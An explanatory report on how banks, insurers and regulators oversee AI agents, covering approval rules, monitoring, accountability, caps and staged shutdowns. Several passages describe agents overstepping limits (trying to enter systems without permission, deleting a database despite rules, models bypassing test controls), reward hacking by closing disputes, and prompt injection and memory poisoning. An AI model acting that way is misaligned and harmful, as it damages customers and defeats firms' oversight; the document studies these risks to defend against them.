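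In the latest dispute, UnitedHealth sought to use the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from reconsidering prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine could defeat the claim that members paid too much, even if the company broke its promise about who would decide. The plaintiffs objected that the defence came far too late, but on 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed it in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October. When UnitedHealth filed its answer three days later, the court had not certified a class, which it must do before the plaintiffs can represent other members.

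The surviving claims depend on what UnitedHealth promised, so a win for the plaintiffs would not establish a general right to a human decision. Another insurer with different policy wording might win on the same facts. The court is also not deciding whether UnitedHealth's refusals were medically right.

Humana, which also uses nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit. In the separate case over PxDx, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that Cigna members have asked a California court to approve a class of three million people. If the court agrees, it could judge Cigna's practice as a whole, which rarely happens in individual appeals.

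### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach from data protection law. It regulates the system and the people who oversee it, and its strictest duties for lenders and insurers apply to "high-risk" uses. In finance, there are two:

- assessing the creditworthiness of individuals or giving them a credit score, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance

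Many of the agents described so far fall outside these categories. Agents that refund card payments, screen for fraud or settle claims for spoiled food are not high-risk on these grounds, and neither are agents that assess loans to companies or price car insurance. Even a private insurer's tool for deciding health claims seems to fall outside the insurance category, which covers risk assessment and pricing. A tool like nH Predict, if used in Europe, could therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties while affecting patients more than many tools subject to them.

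The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, but never systems that profile individuals. A bank whose credit agent evaluates applicants' finances probably couldn't avoid the rules by describing the agent as an assistant that prepares files.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. How much oversight the system needs depends on its risk, autonomy and context.

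Article 26 applies to the deployer, the firm that uses the system. A bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A bank that builds its own credit agent may have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

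Neither article requires a person to approve every loan. A bank could comply with Article 26 of the AI Act by having a well-trained team monitor an agent, with the power to overrule it (human-on-the-loop oversight). Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each individual refusal, so the bank would also need an exception and a way for the applicant to contest the decision. If an employee approves each refusal, the bank might fall outside Article 22, but it would breach Article 26 if she has no training or authority.

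The EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously harms their interests. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the protections in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that aren't solely automated.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For now, a European borrower who wants to challenge an agent's refusal has to rely mainly on data protection and consumer credit law.

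### When agents may approve but not refuse

Many firms respond to these laws by letting the AI agent approve requests but allowing only a person to deny them. Cigna's PxDx works this way, and UnitedHealth describes a similar arrangement with human coordinators in place of the agent.

The rule gives most customers a quick answer and lets reviewers spend their time on the cases where a mistake would leave someone without money or care.

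The rule protects a customer only if approval helps her. A borrower can suffer for years from a loan she can't afford, and if a criminal has persuaded a customer to send money, she needs the bank to stop the payment. For loans and payments, the bank should review risky approvals as well as refusals.

An approval can also be a partial refusal. If a doctor requests 30 days of rehabilitation and the system approves 14, it has refused the other 16, at least for now. California's ban on software that modifies or delays care covers such cases. American credit law is less strict about partial approvals. If a lender offers a smaller loan than the applicant requested and she accepts it, Regulation B doesn't treat this as an adverse decision, so it doesn't entitle her to the reasons.

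Article 22 applies even if a firm automatically approves every applicant, because a loan agreement clearly has a legal effect. An approval is usually easier for the bank to justify, and a satisfied borrower has little reason to contest it, but the limits on health data still apply.

#### Unequal waits and unequal scrutiny

The rule can treat customers unequally even when no agent refuses anyone. In an invented example, two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 loan applicants, all of whom qualify. The agent is less certain about group B, perhaps because more of its members are recent immigrants with short credit histories. A review takes five days, and reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants they see.

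| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at once by the agent | 900 | 700 |
| Sent to a person | 100 | 300 |
| Wrongly refused by a person | 10 | 30 |
| Approved in the end | 99% | 97% |
| Average wait | 0.5 days | 1.5 days |

An applicant in group B is three times as likely to wait and three times as likely to be wrongly refused, yet the approval rates differ by only two percentage points, which someone reading a monthly report might consider unimportant. The reviewers treated both groups identically, so the whole difference came from which applicants the agent sent to them.

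Waiting can also do harm. A buyer can lose a house while the bank reviews her mortgage application, and a patient waiting for her insurer's decision may go home early because she can't risk paying for another week herself. Some applicants will give up, and the bank may record them as withdrawn. A US lender could approve one group in seconds and another after three weeks and still meet the 30-day limit for both. However, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, so slower service could be unlawful if it resulted from an applicant's race, sex or another protected characteristic.

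If the agent approves all the easy cases, the reviewer also knows that every application she receives is one it did not approve on its own. She may start to look for a reason to refuse, even if the agent makes no recommendation. If reviewers refuse 95% of the cases they receive, the agent has largely settled the outcome by not approving them. An applicant could plausibly argue from the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling that the referral was itself the decision, although the ruling did not concern this arrangement.

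A bank can weaken that signal by mixing in some applications that the agent would have approved, without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers refuse many of those as well, they are either too strict or have found errors that the agent missed. Because this delays some customers who would otherwise have had an immediate answer, the sample should be small and leave out urgent cases.

The bank should also compare what share of each group's applicants the agent refers to a person, how long those applicants wait, how many withdraw, and how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers approve 80% of the referred applicants in group B but only 40% in group A, the agent is probably referring too many good applicants from group B. The bank would miss this if it compared only final refusal rates.

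When nobody reviews a case in time, the default determines what happens to the patient. For a patient already in a rehabilitation centre, the insurer could keep paying until a doctor decides. The insurer would then bear the cost of its own backlog and have a reason to hire enough doctors. If cover stops while the case waits, the patient has in practice been refused without any person deciding to refuse.

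## What do financial supervisors expect of firms that use agents?

The law reserves few decisions for people, so banks and insurers must decide for themselves which of an agent's actions need a person's approval in most cases. Financial supervisors, the authorities that check how firms manage risk and treat customers, expect a firm to be able to say which actions need approval, justify that choice, and identify who is accountable for the result. Supervisors seldom set the approval thresholds, and most of what they have published about agents is guidance, not binding rules.

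### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final report

The Financial Stability Board's final report, published on 15 October 2026, contains 12 practices for firms that use AI. The draft, open for comment from 10 June to 22 July, also contained 12. Four of the practices concern the whole organisation, and eight concern individual uses of AI, from the first risk assessment to dependence on outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk.

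The table compares the advice on human oversight. Its description of the final version comes from InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) and from CNA's report.

| Subject | Draft, June 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must approve | At "appropriate checkpoints", for high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope | When a clear trigger, based on risk, requires it |
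| How much oversight a use needs | Depends on its materiality (how much it matters), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | Depends on the same five factors, and more intensive oversight is critical for higher-risk uses |
| Comparison with staff | Firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Firms recognise that agents don't reason like people |

The change on approval is smaller than it looks, because the Board's draft already suggested human approval or dual authorisation (two approvals) for transactions above a certain value. It also suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to send the money. But a bank could have followed the draft by writing that staff approve "high-risk refunds", without defining the term. A clear trigger would specify which refunds need approval, for example any refund above £500 or to an account the customer has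 never used.

According to CNA, the Board strengthened its advice on agents because of the comments it received, firms' growing interest in the technology and its distinct risks. The final report includes a case study of a large life insurer. DIGIT reports that testers could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and that one agent tried to delete data files. Such an agent may not stop to ask for approval, so the trigger for approval has to be part of a runtime check.

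The Board also recommended in the draft that firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another, based on the agent's performance or users' requests. Suppose a bank lets an agent issue refunds alone as long as no more than 2% are wrong, and staff check a random 300 each week. At a 2% error rate, they would find six errors on average. If they find nine, the bank might want to bring back approval for every refund. But staff would find nine or more errors about one week in seven even if the agent's true error rate were still 2%.

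A trigger at 12 errors would give a false alarm only about once a year, but if the true error rate doubled to 4%, it would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the change in any one week. The bank could use both thresholds, checking a larger sample after nine errors and bringing back approval after 12.

Triggers can also go out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the final report that agents can change if they "gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". For example, a bank may let its agent order replacement cards without approval because they go to the address on file. If the bank later lets the same agent update addresses, also without approval, a criminal with a customer's login could change the address to his own and then order a card. The bank should therefore review its triggers whenever it adds a tool, changes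 the agent's instructions or receives a new model from its supplier.

The Board gave firms more freedom over what they tell customers. Under the draft, a firm does not always have to disclose that it uses AI, but it may tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot or when AI could materially influence a decision about them. It may also let them ask for human help or a review of the AI's output. A bank that followed only this advice might not tell a customer that an agent had refused her refund, which would make her less likely to ask for a person.

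### Why "synthetic employees" was a poor comparison

In the draft, the Board suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents as they use more of them. The comparison with employees is somewhat useful because an agent, like a new employee, needs its own identity, limited permissions and someone responsible for its work, and the firm has to withdraw its access when the job ends.

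In its reply of 22 July 2026, JPMorgan Chase objected to the phrase "synthetic employees", although it accepted that some controls on agents might resemble those for staff. The bank wanted firms to focus on tracing each action to the agent that took it and holding people accountable. The Board then dropped the phrase. In its final report, it warns instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA.

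This difference affects how much authority a firm should give an agent based on its record. If an employee has handled 5,000 small refunds well, her manager can reasonably hope she would ask about a very strange one. An agent with the same record might process the strange refund like all the others. It might also meet a target in a harmful way. If the bank tells it to reduce open disputes, it could close every case in which the customer is slow to reply. It could do this to thousands of customers in an afternoon, far more than a careless employee might.

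Human resources controls also work partly because most employees try to avoid being warned or dismissed for carelessness. A bank can correct an agent or switch it off, but it can't count on that prospect to make the agent careful. The phrase "synthetic employee" also risked giving managers an excuse, since they could blame the software and leave out the person who gave it permission to act.

### What national supervisors have added

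American banking supervisors' main guidance on models, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 of April 2026, doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, but the Fed still expects banks to govern both. The guidance addresses model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or uses a sound one wrongly.

SR 26-2 can apply to only part of the process for handling a loan application. If a lending agent calls a conventional scoring model, the bank manages the scoring model under SR 26-2. The guidance does not cover the agent, which gathers the applicant's records, decides when to call the model and acts on the score, even though an error in either could lead the bank to wrongly refuse the loan. The bank could test both with the same rigour, but SR 26-2 gives little indication of how much testing of the agent an examiner would consider enough.

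FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, lists human oversight and limits on agents' behaviour among the matters for firms to consider in its 2026 oversight report. A broker could, for instance, let an agent draft a client's order but block it from placing the order until an employee approves.

In Britain, firms told the Bank of England at roundtables that agents make the human-in-the-loop approach harder to apply. An employee can review a proposed loan, but the proposal may result from dozens of steps, some of them possibly taken by other agents. If the employee sees only the proposal, she is also approving steps she hasn't seen.

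The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Since the duty concerns outcomes, a bank can't meet it just by showing that an employee clicked "approve" on every refusal. The duty also doesn't specify how many refusals a person should read.

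European supervisors have mostly explained how existing financial rules fit with the AI Act. The European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions. EIOPA, the insurance supervisor, issued an opinion the same year on insurers' AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. EIOPA expects human oversight, record-keeping and data governance in proportion to the risk. So an insurer whose agent settles claims for spoiled food may have no high-risk duties under the Act but still have to explain the agent's controls to its supervisor.

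In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that also cover agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. An agent that issues refunds on its own would rate higher for reliance than one that drafts them for an employee, even if both run on the same model. A firm could use the authority's separate SAFR framework to enforce the limits it has chosen.

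### Approval at many points, or monitoring of outcomes?

Supervisors and firms broadly agree that people should approve some actions. They disagree about how many actions need approval and how far firms may rely on monitoring results, partly with AI, for the rest.

One reason to monitor agents is how fast they work. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the Board's warning in the draft that the risks can "materialise at great speed". Agents could stray from what the firm intended before staff noticed or could step in.

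JPMorgan Chase argues that human review has practical limits, particularly where several agents work together, so firms also need runtime checks and automatic escalation. It says effective oversight "need not always require real-time human intervention". A firm could instead use alerts for exceptions, check samples of completed work and carry out reviews after the event. Periodic spot checks may be enough for low-risk systems, while higher-risk ones may need more continuous oversight.

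JPMorgan Chase still calls human-in-the-loop oversight an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions, and accepts that some may need dual authorisation. Its criteria for when an agent must stop or ask, such as reversibility and sensitivity, are close to those in SAFR. But the bank is still building the framework it describes for more advanced agents, and gives no results. It also has a commercial interest in rules that let it run agents with fewer reviewers.

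Approving steps in every case can take much more staff time than checking a sample of finished cases. Suppose a bank's agent opens 1,000 accounts a day. If staff approve three steps in each case, at two minutes a step, the approvals take 100 hours a day. If they instead examine 5% of the finished cases for 20 minutes each, the work takes less than 17 hours.

The cheaper method, checking a sample, leaves 950 new accounts a day unexamined. If criminals open 1% of new accounts, then on average they open 20 every two days, and the sample includes one of them. Requiring approval at each step would put all 20 in front of an employee. But an employee who approves a step every two minutes makes 240 decisions in an eight-hour day, and may well miss signs of crime. More approval points therefore don't guarantee that the bank will catch more criminals.

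In the draft, the Board describes a middle option called "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI monitors the agents and alerts people, who then decide what to do. The Board thinks firms may need this as they add more uses of AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presents this as the direction of the Board's advice. That fairly describes the advice on monitoring, but the Board also recommends human approval for high-risk actions, limits on access to payment systems and human spot checks.

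AI monitoring still leaves people with a lot of work. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. If it detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others, staff receive about 218 alerts a day, 200 of them false alarms. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 18 hours to read, far less than checking all 10,000 actions would take. But an employee who has just closed eleven false alarms may close the next alert without reading it properly. The monitor also misses two harmful actions a day, which nobody will see unless the bank checks some of the unflagged actions.

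Firms that check only outcomes can also miss serious failures. If a claims agent pays the right amount after opening the medical records of the claimant's whole family, the payment will look fine. The Board therefore advises firms to check the steps an agent took as well as whether it reached its goal, and to watch for agents that query more databases than the task requires. JPMorgan Chase recommends much the same. Checking the steps makes monitoring more expensive than checking outcomes alone.

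#### How much choice should firms have?

The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists replies to the consultation from many industry groups, including the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and a trade body for American property insurers. GFMA (2026), an association of financial market firms, asked the FSB to keep its approach proportionate and based on principles. It did not want anyone to turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules.

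Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, took the opposite view. It warned that firms with a commercial incentive to move fast would choose from a list of voluntary options, and that the list could become a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing".

GFMA is probably right that one set of thresholds would suit few firms. A £10,000 payment may be routine for a bank's corporate treasury service and ruinous for a retail customer. But Better Markets' objection still applies if thresholds vary by firm, since a firm could choose spot checks for everything and call this proportionate.

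Supervisors could deal with much of this problem by asking each firm to compare, for every type of action, how long its monitoring takes to find an error with how long the firm has to undo it. A bank that usually discovers a wrongly blocked card within an hour can lift the block, but an hour after a wrong transfer abroad, the money may already be out of reach. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable choice for the card, provided an hour without it wouldn't leave the customer stranded. The transfer needs a check before the money leaves, either by a person or by a fixed rule that has proved reliable. Firms would have to support their estimates with evidence from tests and past errors.

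### Who is accountable when an agent errs?

The Financial Stability Board holds that a firm remains accountable to its supervisor even when machines do most of the monitoring. It is harder to decide who inside the firm should answer for an error.

JPMorgan Chase distinguishes accountability from oversight. Accountability means that an identifiable person owns the system, its approved use, its controls and the material decisions made through it. Oversight is how people monitor, challenge or stop the agent. At a bank that followed this approach, an employee who reviewed refunds would provide oversight, while the head of card disputes might be accountable for the agent. If the head gave reviewers 30 seconds per refund and one of them missed a fraud, the head could still be accountable even though the reviewer had signed off on the refund.

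The British Senior Managers Regime makes senior managers personally accountable. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can act against the manager only if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An AI agent's mistake doesn't by itself prove that the manager failed to take those steps.

Suppose an agent sends 60 refunds to the wrong accounts. The manager responsible would have a good defence if they had read the test results, set a sensible limit and made sure that staff could stop the agent, and staff did stop it within minutes. The defence would be much weaker if the manager had doubled the agent's limit the week before, despite two warnings from compliance.

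The cause of an error matters too. One way for a bank to divide responsibility for a wrong refund would be as follows.

| Cause | Who should have to explain it |
|---|---|
| The agent's limit was too high | The manager who owns the agent's use for refunds |
| A runtime check contained the wrong rule | The people who wrote and approved the rule |
| An employee approved the refund without opening the payment history | The employee, and her manager if the workload left no time to open it |
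| A supplier changed the model and the agent began to misread messages | The manager responsible for the supplier, and whoever should have tested the new version |

The bank needs to agree on such a division before anything goes wrong, or each team will have a reason to blame another. In the draft, the Board recommends documenting who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. It also advises firms to have staff who did not design or build a system monitor it once it is live, because they should be more objective.

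A record of names may not be enough when agents pass work to each other. A company's treasury agent might request a cash forecast from a forecasting agent, then instruct a payment agent to move the money. If the transfer is too large, the log may show only that the payment agent followed a valid instruction. JPMorgan Chase recommends keeping records that show who authorised an important action, within what limits, and how that authority passed from one agent to the next. The bank could then tell whether the forecast was wrong or the treasury agent requested more than its mandate allowed.

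A bank that buys an agent from a supplier may not know when the supplier has changed the model behind it. JPMorgan Chase wants policymakers to set minimum controls for suppliers and to expect them to share enough information with the firms that use their products. JPMorgan has an interest in this proposal, which would move some of the cost from banks to technology companies, but banks do need the information. A bank remains answerable for an agent it bought, and it can explain an error only if it can see what happened. Until those minimums exist, it has to obtain what it needs by contract, including notice before the supplier changes the model and access to the agent's logs after an error.

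## What goes wrong when agents act, and how is the damage limited?

Few confirmed incidents at banks are public. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), no bank had suffered an incident of this kind by late November. This does not cover ordinary errors, such as a wrong refund, which a bank would normally settle privately with the customer. Some of the best-documented failures therefore come from older automated systems or from outside finance.

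### Errors in ordinary cases

An agent can choose the wrong action and carry it out without error. Suppose a customer has two £180 payments to the same merchant and disputes one, but the agent refunds the other. The refund tool works, the ledger matches, and the agent confirms that the money has arrived. Each technical check passes because the agent's mistake was choosing the wrong payment.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a similar error at a large American stockbroker. In October 2011, Knight Capital ran a weekend disaster drill with test data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to produce live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Checking the date of the data might have helped, though checking the format of the quotes would not have.

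An agent can also abandon a task without telling anyone. A tool may fail to respond, or the agent may be waiting for a document the customer doesn't know she has to send. The case stays marked "in progress", but nobody is working on it. Something similar happened to the American customer whose bank promised to open a dispute and hadn't done so a week later, although it isn't clear whether software was to blame.

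Some US banks now limit how long an agent can keep working. This contains the damage if the agent goes wrong, but unfinished cases will be abandoned unless the system passes them to a person. The bank can detect abandoned cases by counting. If an agent opens 1,000 disputes in a week, closes 930 and passes 55 to staff, the bank has to account for the other 15.

Other errors spread because agents later in the process treat them as facts. Suppose an agent reads a loan applicant's monthly income of £4,200 as her annual income. A second agent finds that she can't afford the loan, and a third drafts a clear letter explaining why. An employee who reviews the file sees three agents in agreement, but the second and third relied on the first agent's mistake.

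If the bank also saves the wrong income to the applicant's record, the error will affect her next application. The system should check the figure against her original payslip before any refusal. When the bank corrects the figure, it should look for other decisions that used the wrong one.

### Actions the firm never allowed

An agent can exceed its mandate while pursuing a goal the firm gave it. One cause is reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score through a shortcut without doing the intended job. For example, an agent might close disputes just because customers are slow to reply.

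Written instructions may not stop an agent from taking destructive actions. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) mentions an agent from the coding company Cursor that deleted a company's database despite rules against such actions. The account is brief and second-hand, so it doesn't establish why this happened. If the agent had been given only the permissions it needed, a practice called least privilege, it normally couldn't have deleted the database.

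An attacker can also give an agent instructions by hiding them in an invoice, an email or a claim attachment, which is called prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives both the firm's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and can't always distinguish instructions it should follow from other text. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt injection among banks' current concerns but doesn't cite a confirmed loss.

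In a variant called memory poisoning, the attacker plants false information in the store of knowledge that an agent consults. One poisoned entry can affect many later cases, so the bank must both delete it and find every case the agent handled while it was there.

Filters will miss some attacks, so the firm should assume that somebody will eventually deceive the agent. Deceiving the agent isn't enough to redirect the money if the payment system takes the supplier's account number from the bank's own records and accepts only the exact payment that an employee approved.

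### When many agents fail together

A bank may run hundreds of copies of an agent, but they will tend to make the same mistakes if they share a model. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims a day that depend on one unusual policy clause. If its claims handlers have a 5% chance of misreading the clause each time, they will get about five claims wrong. An agent that always misreads the same one in 20 clauses has the same average error rate across all clauses, but if this clause is one of them, it will get all 100 claims wrong.

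The same problem can affect several firms at once. The Financial Stability Board warns that firms relying on common models, data or infrastructure may behave alike, which could worsen a market panic. Buying a second agent from another supplier may not reduce this risk if both suppliers use the same underlying model.

An outage at JPMorgan Chase in November 2026 also disrupted other banks. Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026) reports that experts linked recent outages to the rushed installation of security fixes, not to AI agents. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, called JPMorgan's outage an isolated incident. The outage therefore shows how a problem at one bank can disrupt others, but it is not an example of a shared AI model failing.

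### Knight Capital's unread warnings

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital sent unwanted orders to the stock market for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The system was an order router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It followed fixed rules and contained no AI agent, but staff missed warnings, and how they missed them is relevant to people who supervise agents.

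Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the counter that this function used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated the old function, so on the missed server the switch started the old code.

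Without its counter, the old function kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that they were complete, but that information never reached the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to about four million trades.

From 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's computers sent a group of staff 97 emails naming the router and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. According to the SEC, a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the loss.

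After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from.

Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and owing about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about one second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $200 million, a hundred times the limit, would have taken effect in less than a minute and a half. Even an attentive employee would have struggled to diagnose the problem that quickly.

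Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was about 38 times the penalty, so the firm already had a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident. But after the test-data loss in 2011, it had changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

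A bank could easily repeat the mistake with the emails by sending its agents' warnings to a shared inbox. Each serious warning should go to a named person and, like an escalated payment, have a deadline and a default action, such as pausing the agent's payments. Because 97 emails are easier to ignore than one phone call, the system should also combine repeated messages about one fault into a single alert.

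### When a customer's own agent makes the mistake

In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that American banks had found customers' own AI agents inside accounts. Many customers had given the agents their login details. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays the report, which claimed that some agents had tried to go beyond their instructions and that others had contacted customer service centres.

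There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money as a result. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move money each week, which is very few for a firm of its size.

An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank, so the bank can't easily give the agent a lower spending limit.

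| Firm | Access for outside agents | Who bears the loss, according to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logging in with a customer's password; read-only data through approved services | From January 2027, its terms treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own |
| Citi | No logging in or transactions; limited read-only data | The customer is responsible for agents she admits |
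| Wells Fargo | No outright block | From 24 November 2026, the customer uses agents at her own risk |
| Bank of America | Limited | Under terms changed by November 2026, the customer is responsible for an agent's mistakes |

In October, Bank of America was still working out who should be liable when an AI agent causes a loss, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that by November the bank had changed its terms to make the customer liable. The bank also wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. The customer could then correct a wrong amount if she reads the screen before approving.

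Banks also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents from moving money. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The Paypers reports that paying 3% on this money would cost them about $47 billion a year. The security argument for blocking agents deserves some scrutiny, because an agent that moves a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest may be doing what she wants.

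#### Who pays under American law?

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay a $200 electricity bill, but the agent sends $2,000. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers. A customer who loses her card and tells the bank within two business days of finding out is liable for at most $50, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

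Her difficulty is that she gave the agent access. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes an exclusion for transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card, code or other means of access. The exclusion applies unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under an older version of the official commentary, reproduced in ChanRobles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, the customer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them. If the same reasoning applies to an agent, she bears the loss of the extra $1,800.

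An agent is not a family member, and the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits "person" to human beings and organisations. But this may not help the customer. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can argue that she made the transfer herself. If the company that runs the agent made the transfer, the bank can argue that she gave that company her login.

A customer has a stronger argument against being held responsible if a criminal took over her agent, because she never gave the criminal access. Citi's new terms would leave her responsible even then, according to TechRadar. But Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that banks' warnings don't automatically override federal consumer law. The Paypers reports that officials think the law may need clarifying.

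A customer who stops trusting an agent should tell her bank immediately, because deleting the app may not end her liability. The bank then needs a way to act on her message. National Law Review suggests that the bank record the agent's name and provider, change the customer's credentials and reset her registered devices.

She might also have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Responsibility would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contracts involved, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. TechRadar reports that she faces no extra liability if she uses one of Citi's own AI tools instead.

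### Caps on value and speed

A firm can't prevent every error by its own agents, but it can limit the cost of one. For payments, an upper limit on the loss is

largest payment × payments per hour × hours until the agent stops

Suppose an agent may issue up to 60 refunds an hour, each of up to £500, and staff need three hours to notice a problem and stop it. The bank could lose at most £90,000. Without the limit on the number of refunds, an agent issuing one a second could lose the bank £5.4 million. Capping the total refunded at £5,000 an hour would limit the loss to £15,000 in either case.

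The cap must block payments automatically. Knight had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. The cap must also include payments that the agent has requested but the bank has not yet sent. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. The cap should also cover all agents together. If 20 agents each have an hourly cap of £5,000, the bank could lose £100,000 in an hour.

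Caps can block legitimate work when demand rises for a good reason. An insurer that normally receives 40 claims a day for spoiled food might receive 2,000 after a storm, and a low daily cap would stop the agent when customers most need quick payments. A senior employee could raise the daily cap for two days after confirming the storm. The maximum for each claim can stay the same, because the amount of food each household can lose hasn't changed.

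One source told Reuters that some US banks are now limiting how much work an agent can do, partly to reduce the damage if it goes wrong.

### Holding and reversing payments

A firm can also hold payments before sending them. If a bank discovers half of its agent's wrong payments within four hours, a four-hour hold gives it a chance to stop that half. The hold helps only if someone looks for errors during those hours. It also delays every correct payment, so the bank might apply it only to new recipients and let an employee release urgent payments early.

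If a customer has already spent a mistaken £180 refund, taking it back could leave her overdrawn, so the bank may have to agree a repayment plan with her or accept the loss.

After a large failure, the bank needs a list of every action the agent took while the fault was present. It should test the correction on a few cases first, because a hurried repair can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

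Restoring an earlier version of the agent may not be possible either. The Financial Stability Board warned in its draft that recovery and rollback can be difficult or impossible for some AI systems. Before accepting an update, the bank should find out whether its supplier will keep the old version available, and for how long.

### Shutting down in stages

If a kill switch can only turn an agent off completely, staff may hesitate to use it, because doing so would also stop thousands of correct actions. A staged shutdown lets them restrict the agent in steps. The following triggers are invented.

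| Stage | Example of a trigger | What the agent may do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Refunds reach twice their usual hourly number | Issue refunds up to £50 | Approve larger refunds |
| Propose only | A sample shows that 4% of refunds are wrong | Prepare cases | Approve every refund |
| Stop | Payments that nobody can explain, or signs of an attack | Nothing | Handle urgent cases themselves |

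The system can apply the first stage automatically. The bank should name several employees who can stop the agent completely without asking the team that runs it, and at least one of them should always be on duty. Restarting the agent should require more evidence than stopping it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a fault that continues.

Switching off an agent may not stop everything it started, because it may have scheduled payments for the next day or given tasks to other agents. Four sources told Reuters that US banks were reviewing kill switches to disconnect faulty or compromised agents and find any processes they had created. Banks are also keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach so that an agent can't alter the evidence.

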